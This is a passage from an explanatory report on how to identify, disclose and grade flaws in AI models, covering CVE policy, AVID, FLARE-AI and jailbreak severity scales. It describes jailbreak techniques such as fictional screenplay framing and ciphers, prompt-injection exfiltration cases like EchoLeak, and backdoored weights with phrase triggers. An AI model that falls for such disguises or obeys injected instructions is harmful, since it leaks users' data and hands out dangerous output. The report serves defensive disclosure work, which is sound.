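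For prompt injection, NVIDIA's position works fairly well. The developer of the email assistant can restrict what it sends, give the fix a version number and tell users to upgrade. A 2026 CVE Record listed in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* follows this pattern. It covers a prompt that bypassed human approval in Amazon's agent tools, and it lists a fixed version. According to Keller, the AI working group also leans toward NVIDIA's position.

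Application developers have fewer options against jailbreaks. A bank can restrict its chatbot to questions about accounts, but a general-purpose assistant has to answer almost anything. Its developer can filter requests, though David C warns that blocking known hostile phrases works poorly against prompt injection because attackers can reword them endlessly, and the same is true of jailbreaks.

If the weights are public, someone who wants to extract training data may not need to go through an application. They can download the model and query it on their own machine, where nobody limits or monitors the queries. Only the publisher can produce a better model.

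Sometimes a CVE ID belongs to a product but the fix is made to the model inside it. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID login system that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". NVIDIA could accept this ID because Face ID is an application, and Apple controlled both the application and the model. But suppose fifty companies build products on someone else's model and all inherit the same fault. In ordinary software, products that share a faulty library share one ID. Giving each company's workaround a separate ID would hide the common cause. NVIDIA's best answer is that the fault may be dangerous in only a few of the products, and that a model's publisher often can't supply a real fix, while a library's maintainer usually can.

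### The exception for backdoored weights

NVIDIA concedes that deliberately backdoored models "may warrant CVE-level tracking". A backdoor planted through poisoned training data is reproducible and specific to certain weights, and NVIDIA calls it a "discrete, trackable artifact". It passes the second test because users who know which file is bad can stop using it.

The company is cautious even here, and says that checking where data and files come from is often the better answer. Those checks are useful before anyone installs a model, but if a publisher unknowingly trains on poisoned data and then signs the weights, the signature will still be valid. Once somebody discovers the backdoor, a shared ID would help people who have already downloaded the file find out that their copy is affected.

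Making an exception for backdoored models means accepting that weights can contain the flaw. It also undermines the argument that models are working as designed, because a backdoored model applies its parameters as trained too. If backdoors can get CVE IDs anyway, that argument can't justify denying them to jailbreaks or leaks.

An attacker's intent matters little to someone deciding whether to delete a model file, although NVIDIA could argue that intent separates a backdoor, which is sabotage, from a jailbreak, which exposes an ordinary limitation. If a model inserted the same security hole into code whenever a certain phrase appeared, its users would need the same warning whether an attacker had planted the behaviour or the model had learned it by accident from bad examples. NVIDIA would be more consistent if it dropped the word "deliberately" and allowed a CVE ID for any reproducible security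 fault specific to identifiable weights. Most jailbreaks would still fail that test, but some leaks of training data would pass.

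## The case for giving identifiers to flaws in models

NVIDIA would assign identifiers to flaws in models only when the weights are backdoored. Others think that flaws in models generally need shared IDs, along with an agreed way to warn everyone they affect. This idea predates ChatGPT. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, Dempsey (2021) argued that the software industry's disclosure practices could help address attacks on machine learning. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) added in *Securing AI* that those practices would have to be adapted.

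Some supporters want the CVE Program to number these flaws. Others want a separate system that accepts a much wider range of problems and passes some of them on to CVE. Scanners and patching policies already use CVE IDs, so a flaw with one would reach most security teams without extra effort, while a separate system would reach only organisations that chose to follow it. But a separate system could include bias and other faults that have little to do with security, and it wouldn't fill security teams' lists with urgent tasks they can't complete.

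### Widening CVE

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for bringing AI flaws into the CVE Program. The company says defenders already use CVE IDs, CVSS scores and NVD, so building on them is the fastest way to get new standards for AI adopted. It also cites the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encourages people to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels and recommends a new centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure.

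The company's main complaint is that CVE covers vulnerabilities but not malicious components, so defenders have no common list of backdoored models and poisoned datasets. This is somewhat overstated, because the CVE rules already allow an ID for a model that someone has tampered with. But the rules don't clearly cover a model that had a backdoor from the start, and a poisoned dataset may not be a product.

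Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and a longer list of AI flaws would give those products more to detect. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but the proposal lacks practical details, such as how a CNA would describe the affected versions of a model or tell one flaw from another.

In 2020, Spring and colleagues expected IDs for trained models to add no more than several hundred entries a year, when the CVE Program was assigning about 20,000. They thought the main benefit would be better communication. Researchers who attack machine learning systems publish academic papers and have no clear way to reach the security teams that run such systems, so a CVE ID would give both groups something to refer to. They also saw a risk that researchers would take an ID as criticism of their work and become less willing to release their models.

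### A separate system linked to CVE

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a separate list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour of a model "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer would state that intent and scope in a model card, a document describing the model's purpose and limitations.

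Under this definition, the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and not in another. A violent picture is a flaw if the developer promises that the image generator is safe for children, but a successful jailbreak is not a flaw if the developer releases the language model with no protections and lists that as a known limitation. The definition also avoids the question of whether a refusal counts as a security policy, because the model card would state what the developer intended.

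The obvious weakness is that a developer can avoid flaws by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a model from the French company Mistral. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the developer never planned for it. The clause would work only if somebody could measure how people use the model and the developer accepted the result.

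The developer would judge each report first. It could reject a report because the examples don't show the behaviour described or are unrepresentative, or because the model card excludes the problem. The reporter could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without making it public.

The most developed linked system is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. It covers everything from bugs to harmful incidents, an approach that the *FLARE-AI* paper traces partly to a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the project grew out of a 2024 workshop where participants called for standard flaw reports and better ways to share them.

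FLARE-AI can send a report to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's analysts review the report, arrange disclosure if they think it is warranted, and can issue a CVE ID. People can therefore report almost anything without knowing the CVE rules, though only some flaws will get a CVE ID. The analysts still have to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

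### RAND's 31 classes of vulnerability

Both versions need some agreement on what kinds of flaws exist. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) tried to list them in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study for the US research organisation RAND. Most earlier lists start from attacks, but the RAND researchers divided a generative AI system into its components and looked for weaknesses in each. They started with the training data and the step that splits text into units a model can process, then moved through the layers of the neural network to the interfaces people use.

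The researchers identified 31 classes of vulnerability, most of which they consider fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. Ordinary flaws usually come from a specific mistake in code, whereas the AI classes often come from the data, the statistical nature of learning, or trade-offs in what developers train a model to do. Such weaknesses can persist from one version of a model to the next, and many are "only partially patchable". The researchers acknowledge that some traditional computing systems also have lasting design weaknesses, so the difference is partly one of degree.

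The two types can also occur together. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out that an ordinary bug might let an attacker alter a model's input to carry out a prompt injection. A record of that attack would need to mention both the bug and the model's response to the altered input.

Alhajjar and colleagues found the greatest overall risk in training data, because poisoned data can leave a weakness in a model that spreads to every product built on it. They also found many opportunities for attack wherever a system accepts outside text, including documents it looks up to answer a question. They recommend managing some weaknesses as permanent risks, through monitoring and limits on what a system can do. They also call for criteria for classifying AI weaknesses and fitting them into existing vulnerability management.

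The study supports a shared vocabulary more directly than IDs for individual flaws. A class such as "poisoned training data" resembles a CWE entry more than a CVE Record. NVIDIA could also cite the study in its own favour, because users have no fixed version to install if a weakness persists in every version of every model, although they may still need a warning.

### What a flaw report would contain

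The FLARE-AI researchers compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Long forms give the recipient more information but discourage people from finishing them. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30, depending on earlier answers.

The form's first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime, so the system does not accept reports that involve it and instead directs the reporter to the relevant authorities.

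AI developers told the researchers that to act on a report, they need to know the model's name and version, the reporter's location, and whether the reporter used the developer's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms have a field only for the name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google included a question about whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, which affects how quickly the recipient has to respond.

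Cattell and colleagues would have the reporter add a set of inputs and the model's outputs, state whether the problem is a single error or a systematic one, and explain how it contradicts the model card.

A report on a jailbreak might therefore name the model and the date, give the prompt, record that the model produced weapon instructions in 60 of 100 attempts, and cite the developer's ban on such answers. The CVE Record for the Ollama bug could list the affected versions and a fixed one, but most of the useful information about the jailbreak is the evidence that it works.

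People who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no way to report a vulnerability. They found prompt injection in scope in 71% of cases, but jailbreaks in only 27%. A developer may not want even a well-documented jailbreak report, at least through its security channel.

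### When several developers have the same flaw

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on models from three companies would probably now have to fill in three forms. A company that received a report would have little commercial reason to tell the others, and the FLARE-AI researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

A researcher using FLARE-AI writes one machine-readable report and then chooses among dozens of recipients, including developers, government agencies and incident databases. If the researcher tags a particular model in the report, the system adds its developer automatically. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which organisations subscribe to tags. Meta might follow "Llama 3.3", one of its models, while a government agency might follow every flaw that affects cybersecurity.

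Governments have reason to want such reports. According to AI Frontiers, an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

Developers won't learn of a flaw from a tag if nobody has tested their model. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC, told the university that people who find a problem in one model don't usually check whether other vendors' models have it too. She expects CERT/CC to check this once it receives FLARE-AI reports.

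Companies that build products on someone else's model are even harder to reach. Spring and colleagues noted that no list shows which vendors use which models. The FLARE-AI researchers leave for future work any flaws that spread through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They have tried prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

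### Results that vary and fixes that fail

A memory bug usually behaves the same way each time, but a language model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, so a developer who tries a reported jailbreak once may see nothing wrong. CNAs give IDs to intermittent bugs in traditional software, such as those that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, but nearly every flaw in a model is intermittent.

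The natural way to report a model's errors is as a rate. Spring and colleagues suggested that an acceptable error rate could serve as a security policy, which an attacker violates by making errors much more common. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to make mistakes. Its developer learns very little from one missed email, but an easy method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. They also warn that someone reporting a flaw may submit only the failures, so the developer should be able to ask for a fairer sample.

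Low success rates can still matter, because an attacker with free access can keep trying. If a jailbreak works 3% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 100 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to confirm a fix. Suppose the developer retrains the model and the jailbreak then fails 100 times in a row. If the success rate were still 3%, that would happen about 5% of the time. The chance of 300 straight failures at that rate would be roughly one in 10,000, but the result would apply only to that prompt.

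Retraining may also only reduce how often an attack works, or the flaw may return in a later version. Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the examples from each accepted report and rerunning them periodically. A record could then show how often the attack worked on each version and when somebody last tested it. This would be more informative than a single "fixed in" version, though someone would have to pay for the testing indefinitely.

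A flaw can have a CVE ID even if its fix is incomplete, but assigning one would cause trouble for companies with strict patching policies. That is a good reason to keep such flaws in a separate system until users can do something about them.

### Whether publication helps attackers

A CVE Record can describe a memory bug without explaining how to exploit it, and writing a working exploit may take considerable skill. A jailbreak is easier to copy, because someone who learns that a model will give weapon instructions if the request looks like a scene from a play can try it within a minute.

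Coordinated disclosure deals with this by giving the developer time before anyone publishes. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who got ChatGPT to repeat parts of its training data, reported the problem privately to OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing. A public entry could also name the model and the type of harm while the developer keeps the prompt confidential, but then other users could not test their own products against that prompt.

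Delaying disclosure is harder to arrange when several developers' models share the flaw, because the first developer to announce a fix may reveal the attack method to everyone else. Delay also does little to protect model weights that people have already downloaded.

A collection of unfixed flaws is an attractive target for thieves. The FLARE-AI researchers acknowledge this risk, and their system does not store reports centrally. But the recipients have copies, so a report sent to ten organisations is at risk if any one of them is careless.

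Refusing to give model flaws IDs wouldn't keep the flaws secret. People already post jailbreaks on social media, and Spring and colleagues observed that researchers who attack machine learning systems tend to publish without warning anyone first. Compared with that, an organised process that delays publication would probably help defenders more than attackers, at least when the developer can act on the flaw during the delay.

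### One flaw or two

The number of possible jailbreak prompts has no clear limit, so a database can't sensibly give each one an ID. Even giving IDs to only the most powerful ones may be difficult. AI Frontiers reports research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of forbidden requests, in two of four leading models. If each had its own entry, those two models could account for much of the several hundred IDs a year that Spring and colleagues expected for the whole field.

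A database would need to group prompts that show the same flaw. For example, three prompts might ask for the same weapon instructions, one through a scene from a play in which a chemist teaches an apprentice, one through a short story about a teacher and a student, and one through a plain request written in a simple cipher.

Grouping them by harm doesn't work well. All three would count as one flaw because they produce the same instructions, although the cipher has little in common with the fiction. If the play also produced malicious software, it would count as two flaws, even though one change to the model might stop both.

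The CVE Program treats two flaws as separate if a developer could fix one without fixing the other. Suppose a request for weapon instructions gets past a model's refusals in 60 of 100 attempts when disguised as a play, 50 when disguised as a story and 40 when written in cipher. The developer then trains the model to refuse requests disguised as plays, without using the story or the cipher in training. If the rates fall to 2, 3 and 39, the play and the story probably exploit one flaw and the cipher another. The cipher would still count as a separate flaw even if a filter on the model's answers could block the instructions in all three cases, because the retraining fixed the play and the story without fixing the cipher.

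It is difficult to decide what counts as a fix. If the developer blocks only the exact words of the play, the story will still work, and so will the same play with a different chemist. Every wording would then count as a separate flaw. A sensible rule would require a fix to stop reworded versions of the prompt too, but applying it requires knowing which prompts are rewordings of each other. One option is to generate the rewordings automatically, by a published method, before anyone attempts a fix. The choice of method would still be somewhat arbitrary, but different people would get similar counts of flaws.

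Outsiders usually can't run this test on a hosted model because they can't retrain it. They could start with one entry per technique, such as fictional scenes or ciphers, and attach individual prompts as evidence. AVID similarly distinguishes a report of one occurrence from a vulnerability that recurs. If the developer later shows that two prompts under one entry need different fixes, the database can split the entry. The CVE rules also favour a single ID when a CNA is unsure how many to assign, and Spring and colleagues note that this treats splitting an entry as easier than merging two.

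The same jailbreak may also work on many models. Spring and colleagues, discussing a related question about training algorithms, would give two algorithms separate IDs for the same type of flaw, just as two web browsers get separate IDs for the same type of bug. But all models that inherit a flaw from one algorithm would share an ID, because the fix might have to come from the algorithm. The number of IDs for a jailbreak that works on three companies' models therefore depends on its cause. If each company can train it away in its own model, three IDs make sense, but if it comes from a training method they all use, one may be enough. Exact copies of one model would share an ID in either case. Fine-tuned versions are harder to classify because the extra training may have weakened the flaw or made it worse, and somebody would have to test each version.

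## Databases built for AI failures, and severity scales for jailbreaks

A database outside the CVE Program doesn't have to follow the CVE definition of a vulnerability, but its maintainers still have to decide what one entry covers. AVID's volunteers created two kinds of record. A report describes one occurrence of a failure, with evidence, and a vulnerability describes a failure that recurs. AVID compares its vulnerabilities to CVE entries. It treats reports as examples of a vulnerability, so one vulnerability can have several reports.

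AVID's *Base Classes* divides reports into four types by how much measurement supports them. An Issue relies on one example or a handful. An Advisory draws on several incidents but has no statistics. A Measurement includes data and a metric, and a Detection is a Measurement that crosses a set threshold or meets a statistical test. A screenshot of a chatbot giving weapon instructions once would be an Issue. Running the same prompt 100 times and getting instructions 60 times would be a Measurement, or a Detection if the researcher had set a threshold of, say, 5%. This scheme works fairly well for models that fail only some of the time, because readers can see how strong the evidence is.

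### A biased model as a vulnerability

AVID's standard example is AVID-2022-V001, which concerns gender bias in bert-base-uncased. This is a version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which developers have adapted for jobs such as searching and sorting text. BERT learned by filling in missing words, so a simple bias test could blank out the pronoun in a sentence about a nurse and another about an engineer, then compare the probabilities the model gives "she" and "he" in each.

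The entry has two reports, AVID-2022-R0001 and AVID-2022-R0002. According to AVID, each measures the bias in a different context, with its own dataset and metric. Two tests are better evidence of a recurring failure than one, because a single result might come from an odd choice of sentences. They also help a developer who tries to fix the model, because retraining might improve one result but not the other.

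A CNA would almost certainly refuse to give this bias a CVE ID. It appears without an attacker, and nobody gains access to data, alters anything or takes a service down. It could qualify only under the part of the CVE definition about violating a security policy, and fair treatment of nurses and engineers is hard to describe as a security policy.

AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* also counts unintentional failures as vulnerabilities, including demographic bias, poor datasets and models that react too strongly to small changes in their input. It includes them because a company that uses BERT to sort job applications, for example, could do real harm through the model's bias and would want to know about it.

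### How AVID sorts and accepts entries

AVID's volunteers sort failures in two ways, which its *Taxonomy Library* calls views. The effect view is for auditors and has three domains (security, ethics and performance), each divided into categories and subcategories with their own identifiers. The lifecycle view is for developers and has six stages, from understanding the business problem, through preparing data and building the model, to deployment. A vulnerability can have tags from both views and can concern a dataset, a model or a whole system.

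An auditor would look for the BERT bias under ethics, while a developer might look under the data stages, since a model usually picks up such bias from its training text. The stages come from a standard data-mining process, so they suit a company that trains its own models. A company that rents a model over the internet would get less from the stages because it can't see how the provider prepared the data.

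A CNA uses the CVE definition to decide whether to assign an ID, while an AVID editor uses AVID's categories to sort a failure that is already in the database. Two AVID editors could therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak belongs under security or ethics and still publish it.

AVID's first release had 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. In *Introducing AVID v0.1*, co-founder Majumdar invited people to submit failures through a web form or a pull request (a proposed change to the database's files on GitHub). A maintainer has to approve a pull request before it takes effect, but the announcement gives no criteria for approval. It also describes no equivalent of the CVE Program's process for developers to dispute an entry.

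Almost all early contributors found the form tedious. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a newer tool that takes the address of a web page and has an AI agent draft a report from it. This saves the contributor work but makes checking more important, because the agent could misread the page or repeat a researcher's exaggerated claim.

### The 2026 rebuild

AVID grew slowly before its maintainers relaunched it in early 2026. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities, 13 from the first release and 27 added later. The relaunched database has a narrower scope and covers general-purpose AI, which includes downloadable generative models, hosted models and assistants, the tools developers use with them, and finished applications and agents. Majumdar says the scope changed because many of the failures that matter most now happen in whole systems. One of his examples is a flaw in DB-GPT,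 a tool for using language models with databases, that let attackers reach files outside the permitted folder.

AVID's maintainers kept the records from before 2025 but now call them legacy entries, because volunteers had chosen them when AVID covered every kind of machine learning. The label is a warning about scope and doesn't mean the findings were wrong. The legacy entries include the BERT entry, which AVID's documentation still uses to explain the whole design.

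The maintainers have also paused adding vulnerabilities, so all new entries are reports. Majumdar explains that people in the field haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and that AVID wants to work with other organisations on a definition. The CVE Program's AI working group ran into a similar disagreement. The disagreement is more surprising at AVID, which had a broad definition from the start and no patching policies to consider.

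Without new vulnerability entries, nobody is grouping the reports in AVID's *Database*. It lists separate reports on jailbreaks called "Screenplay Deception", "Story Teller", "Show Character Role-Playing" and "Naval Parameters Cipher". The first three sound like variations on one trick, and an editor could once have put them under a single vulnerability. Now readers have to guess from the titles whether they are related.

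The relaunch added 277 reports, and by late March 2026 the listing had more than 320 reports with 2026 numbers. Majumdar planned a new release every week or two. That schedule is ambitious for volunteers but more realistic if software does most of the work.

Most of this growth came from bulk imports. Of the first 322 reports numbered in 2026, 159 are results from running garak, NVIDIA's testing tool, on three models. Another 93 concern flaws that already had CVE IDs, 66 describe jailbreak or prompt injection techniques, and 4 are a mixture. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 alone accounts for 88 reports. Each garak test gets its own report, so AVID's total depends heavily on how many tests people run.

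### The five example flaws in AVID

All five example flaws fall within AVID's scope, and four of them have a fairly close match among those 322 reports.

| Example flaw | Closest report | Report type | CVE ID in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in a model server | AVID-2026-R0047, memory corruption in PyTorch | Advisory | CVE-2025-2998 |
| Code execution on loading a model file | AVID-2026-R0034, a crafted configuration for Keras models | Advisory | CVE-2025-1550 |
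| Prompt injection that leaks data | AVID-2026-R0251, data exfiltration | Issue | None |
| Jailbreak | AVID-2026-R0059, "Urgent Health Inquiry" | Measurement | None |
| Backdoor in published weights | None | None | None |

The first match is loose because PyTorch is a library, not a model server. The Ollama bug got its CVE Record only in May 2026, after these reports, but AVID's software can import any NVD entry by its CVE ID. For bugs like these, AVID mostly repeats information a company's scanner already has. The Keras report is a closer match. The flaw in Keras, a library for building neural networks, let a malicious model file run code when someone loaded it. Four other reports concern picklescan, a program that checks pickle files for dangerous code. Attackers could make it crash or miss that code.

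AVID is more useful for the prompt injection and the jailbreak, which might never get CVE IDs. But the prompt injection report is only an Issue, the report type with the least evidence. Another Issue describes prompt injection against Gemini in Google's office software, which is similar to the email assistant case. The jailbreak report is a Measurement, so it should include figures on how well the attack worked.

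A backdoor in published weights would fit under security, at the level of the model. The absence of backdoors probably reflects the source of the reports more than how common backdoors are. A tool such as garak sends known prompts to a model, and these are unlikely to include an attacker's secret trigger.

### Upkeep and use by defenders

Bulk importing has made the records uneven. Four of the CVE-based reports are titled with only the CVE ID. Two reports on OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, have identical titles but different CVE IDs, so one title may be a copying mistake. Another report describes a flaw in Microsoft accounts that has no obvious link to AI. The maintainers also label every imported CVE an Advisory. AVID defines that type as drawing on multiple incidents, but a CVE Record normally describes one flaw and need not involve any incident.

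None of the 322 reports is a Detection. Each garak report's title includes the model's name and what it was tested with, but not whether it failed. A security team would have to open all 88 reports on Kimi-K2 to find the ones that matter. The maintainers could fix this by setting a failure rate above which a Measurement becomes a Detection, though any single threshold would be hard to defend for tests as different as those for slurs and leaked passwords.

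AVID is probably most useful for choosing a model, which is a different task from patching. Its FAQ gives the example of a data scientist who checks the known bias figures for BERT before using it. Someone could now use AVID to compare Kimi-K2 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, since volunteers ran many of the same garak tests on both.

Collecting AI-related CVEs in one place also has some value because the full list grows by tens of thousands a year. The maintainers now let users sort records by other schemes, including CVSS scores or a company's own categories. However, Majumdar's account of the relaunch mentions companies that contributed reports, such as the security firm Wiz, but no company that uses AVID to protect its systems.

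### Attack techniques and harmful events

AVID, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database each describe a different stage of a failure, though people sometimes confuse AVID with the other two. ATLAS catalogues deliberate attacks, and the AI Incident Database collects harmful events. According to its own description, AVID differs from ATLAS by including unintentional failures, and from the AI Incident Database by giving reproducible details about specific models and datasets.

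Suppose someone gets malicious software from a chatbot by disguising the request as a screenplay, then uses the software to shut down a hospital. ATLAS would describe jailbreaking as a technique that works on many models. AVID could have a report on how often the screenplay disguise worked on this model, and the incident database would have an entry on the shutdown. The BERT bias does not belong in ATLAS, because nobody attacked anything, and it would enter the incident database only if it harmed someone.

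The three collections overlap. AVID's software can import ATLAS case studies, and AVID has a special record class for cases from the incident database. None of the three gives defenders a product name and version range that a scanner can check.

### Mozilla's 0DIN disclosures

Majumdar lists 0DIN as one of the sources for AVID's new reports. 0DIN is a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for flaws they find in generative AI. The 66 reports on jailbreak and prompt injection techniques appear to come mostly from 0DIN's disclosures. They have names such as "Chemist Code Language", "Fortune Cookie Simulator" and "Haiku of Love", and most apply to several models.

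This comes close to numbering jailbreaks the way CVE numbers bugs, except that a single entry covers a technique on every model where it works. Researchers can easily refer to the technique, but a company that fixes its own model has no separate record to mark as fixed.

An attacker can also learn roughly what to try from a name such as "Spelling Mistakes", although turning the idea into a working prompt may take some effort. A vaguer name would reveal less, but it would also be less useful to a defender searching for a technique.

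Of the 66 reports in AVID's listing, 60 are dated 19 February 2026, which looks like the day somebody imported them, so the dates are little help in working out who found what first. It's also hard to tell from the titles how severe a jailbreak is. For example, a jailbreak titled "Haiku of Love" might get a model to write something rude or something that helps a terrorist.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

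CVSS doesn't help with that because it measures effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbreak that affects none of these scores 0, however dangerous the model's answer is. Spring and colleagues had worried about the opposite result, that nearly all flaws in models would score "critical", and a security team would learn very little from either.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS. The scale rates a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, by its scope and by how easy it is to deploy.

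These criteria closely resemble an earlier draft by Anthropic, a member of the Forum. According to Resilient Cyber, the company proposed a shared framework on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Claude Fable 5, which the US government had forced offline. Mitchell (2026) reported on the published draft on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to have consistent terms for describing how much risk a jailbreak poses. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it would not apply to one that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

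A scorer rates the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. A technique that produces mostly useless answers also rates lower on that question, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. The third question concerns a different skill from the first. A jailbreak might produce attack code that impresses experts but take great skill with language models to use, while an easy one might produce nothing an expert would need.

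The total sets a minimum severity level. The scorer can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak, but can't lower it. This is a sensible safeguard, since a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to play them down.

### Scores that change over time

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored high. A jailbreak that gets the same result today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

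The CVSS base score for the Ollama bug, by contrast, depends on the bug and stays the same when attackers get better tools. A jailbreak score needs a date and has to be reviewed later. If a rival company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, existing jailbreaks of the first model may immediately drop to a lower severity level.

That is reasonable for a single jailbreak, but it could mislead people about many jailbreaks taken together. If five models can all be jailbroken to produce the same attack code, each jailbreak adds little to what attackers can get from the other four models. All five jailbreaks could then score low, although attackers would be much worse off if every developer fixed its model. The draft avoids this only if scorers leave other jailbroken models out of the comparison, and it doesn't clearly tell them to.

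The fourth question scores how easily attackers can learn about a technique. A technique that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets 0, but it gets full marks once it is public. Publishing a detailed entry in a public database such as AVID could therefore raise the severity of the jailbreak it describes. An entry that gave only an identifier, the model and the level would avoid most of this problem.

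### What a grade can do without an identifier

A developer can use a severity grade without telling anyone which jailbreak it refers to. For example, it could promise to deal with any CJS-4 finding within a day, or to tell the government about every finding graded CJS-3 or higher. It could track these findings by private reference numbers. Officials who hear that somebody has jailbroken a model could ask for the jailbreak's grade before deciding whether to restrict the model.

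A shared severity scale could also help researchers. According to AI Frontiers, even FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release, finds that these developers dispute the severity of the flaws it reports and decide alone when to update their safeguards. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least tell whether they disagree about the capability gained or about how many attacks the technique works for, though the developer would still decide when to fix the flaw.

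Companies can also exchange severity grades privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page gives jailbreaks and poisoned data as examples. A member that receives ten reports could use the grades to start with the most severe.

But two organisations can't determine from a grade alone whether they are discussing the same jailbreak. Echo and Red Hat could rate the Ollama bug on different scales without confusing anyone because both used the same CVE ID. If two AI companies each announce that they have fixed a CJS-3 jailbreak, outsiders can't tell whether it was the same one. A bank with a chatbot built on one of the companies' models would know that the jailbreak was serious, but not whether its own test prompts include the one that worked.

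## What existing CVE and CWE entries say about attacks on models

While the AI working group was drafting its guidance, CNAs had to decide real cases. In their published records, they have mostly followed NVIDIA's nonbinding advice to assign IDs to applications. They agree much less about which weakness type a prompt injection belongs to, or how much harm it must cause to warrant an ID.

### Prompt injection in three products

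GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and track bugs and tasks on pages called issues. CVE-2024-3303 let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GCVE's *CWE-1427* reproduces the record, which credits a researcher who reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme. GitLab is a CNA and assigned the ID itself. An attacker needed an account and some action by a victim, and GitLab scored the flaw 6.4. Users could fix it by upgrading to version 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2, depending on their release series.

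A scanner can handle this record like any other, but the record is less helpful for learning what went wrong because it doesn't identify the AI feature at fault or what GitLab changed. At publication, both linked reports required permission to read. GitLab may have restricted the feature's access to private issues, rewritten its prompt or changed the model.

GitLab reserved the ID CVE-2024-3303 in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025. Between those dates, MITRE added CWE-1427, a weakness type for this kind of flaw, and GitLab used it. The change history in yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303* shows that in August 2025 NVD staff added the label "noinfo", which they use when they have too little information to choose a type.

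CVE-2025-32711, known as EchoLeak, closely resembles the email assistant example. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work documents and messages. An attacker could put instructions in text that Copilot read, and Copilot would then put private data into a link to the attacker's server. Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that a dozen other products had already had flaws of this kind.

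Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and scored it 9.3. It fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). The record has a dash in place of a version number. Microsoft filed the flaw under CWE-77, command injection. In February 2026 the type changed to CWE-74, which covers injection of any kind, according to the history in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). CWE-1427, a subtype of CWE-77, already existed when the record came out, so the change moved EchoLeak further from the most specific type.

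The third case is CVE-2025-36730 in Windsurf, an AI coding tool. An attacker could put instructions in a file's name, and Windsurf would add the name to the user's prompt and follow the instructions. The security company Tenable assigned the ID and classified the flaw under CWE-1427. The CVE record mentions the model in use, SWE-1, but lists Windsurf as the affected product.

Tenable's record does not name a version that fixes the flaw. It lists only version 1.10.7 as affected and marks all others as unaffected by default, probably because Tenable had tested only that one. A company running 1.10.8 would therefore get no alert, even if that version still had the flaw.

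### An early attack on a classifier

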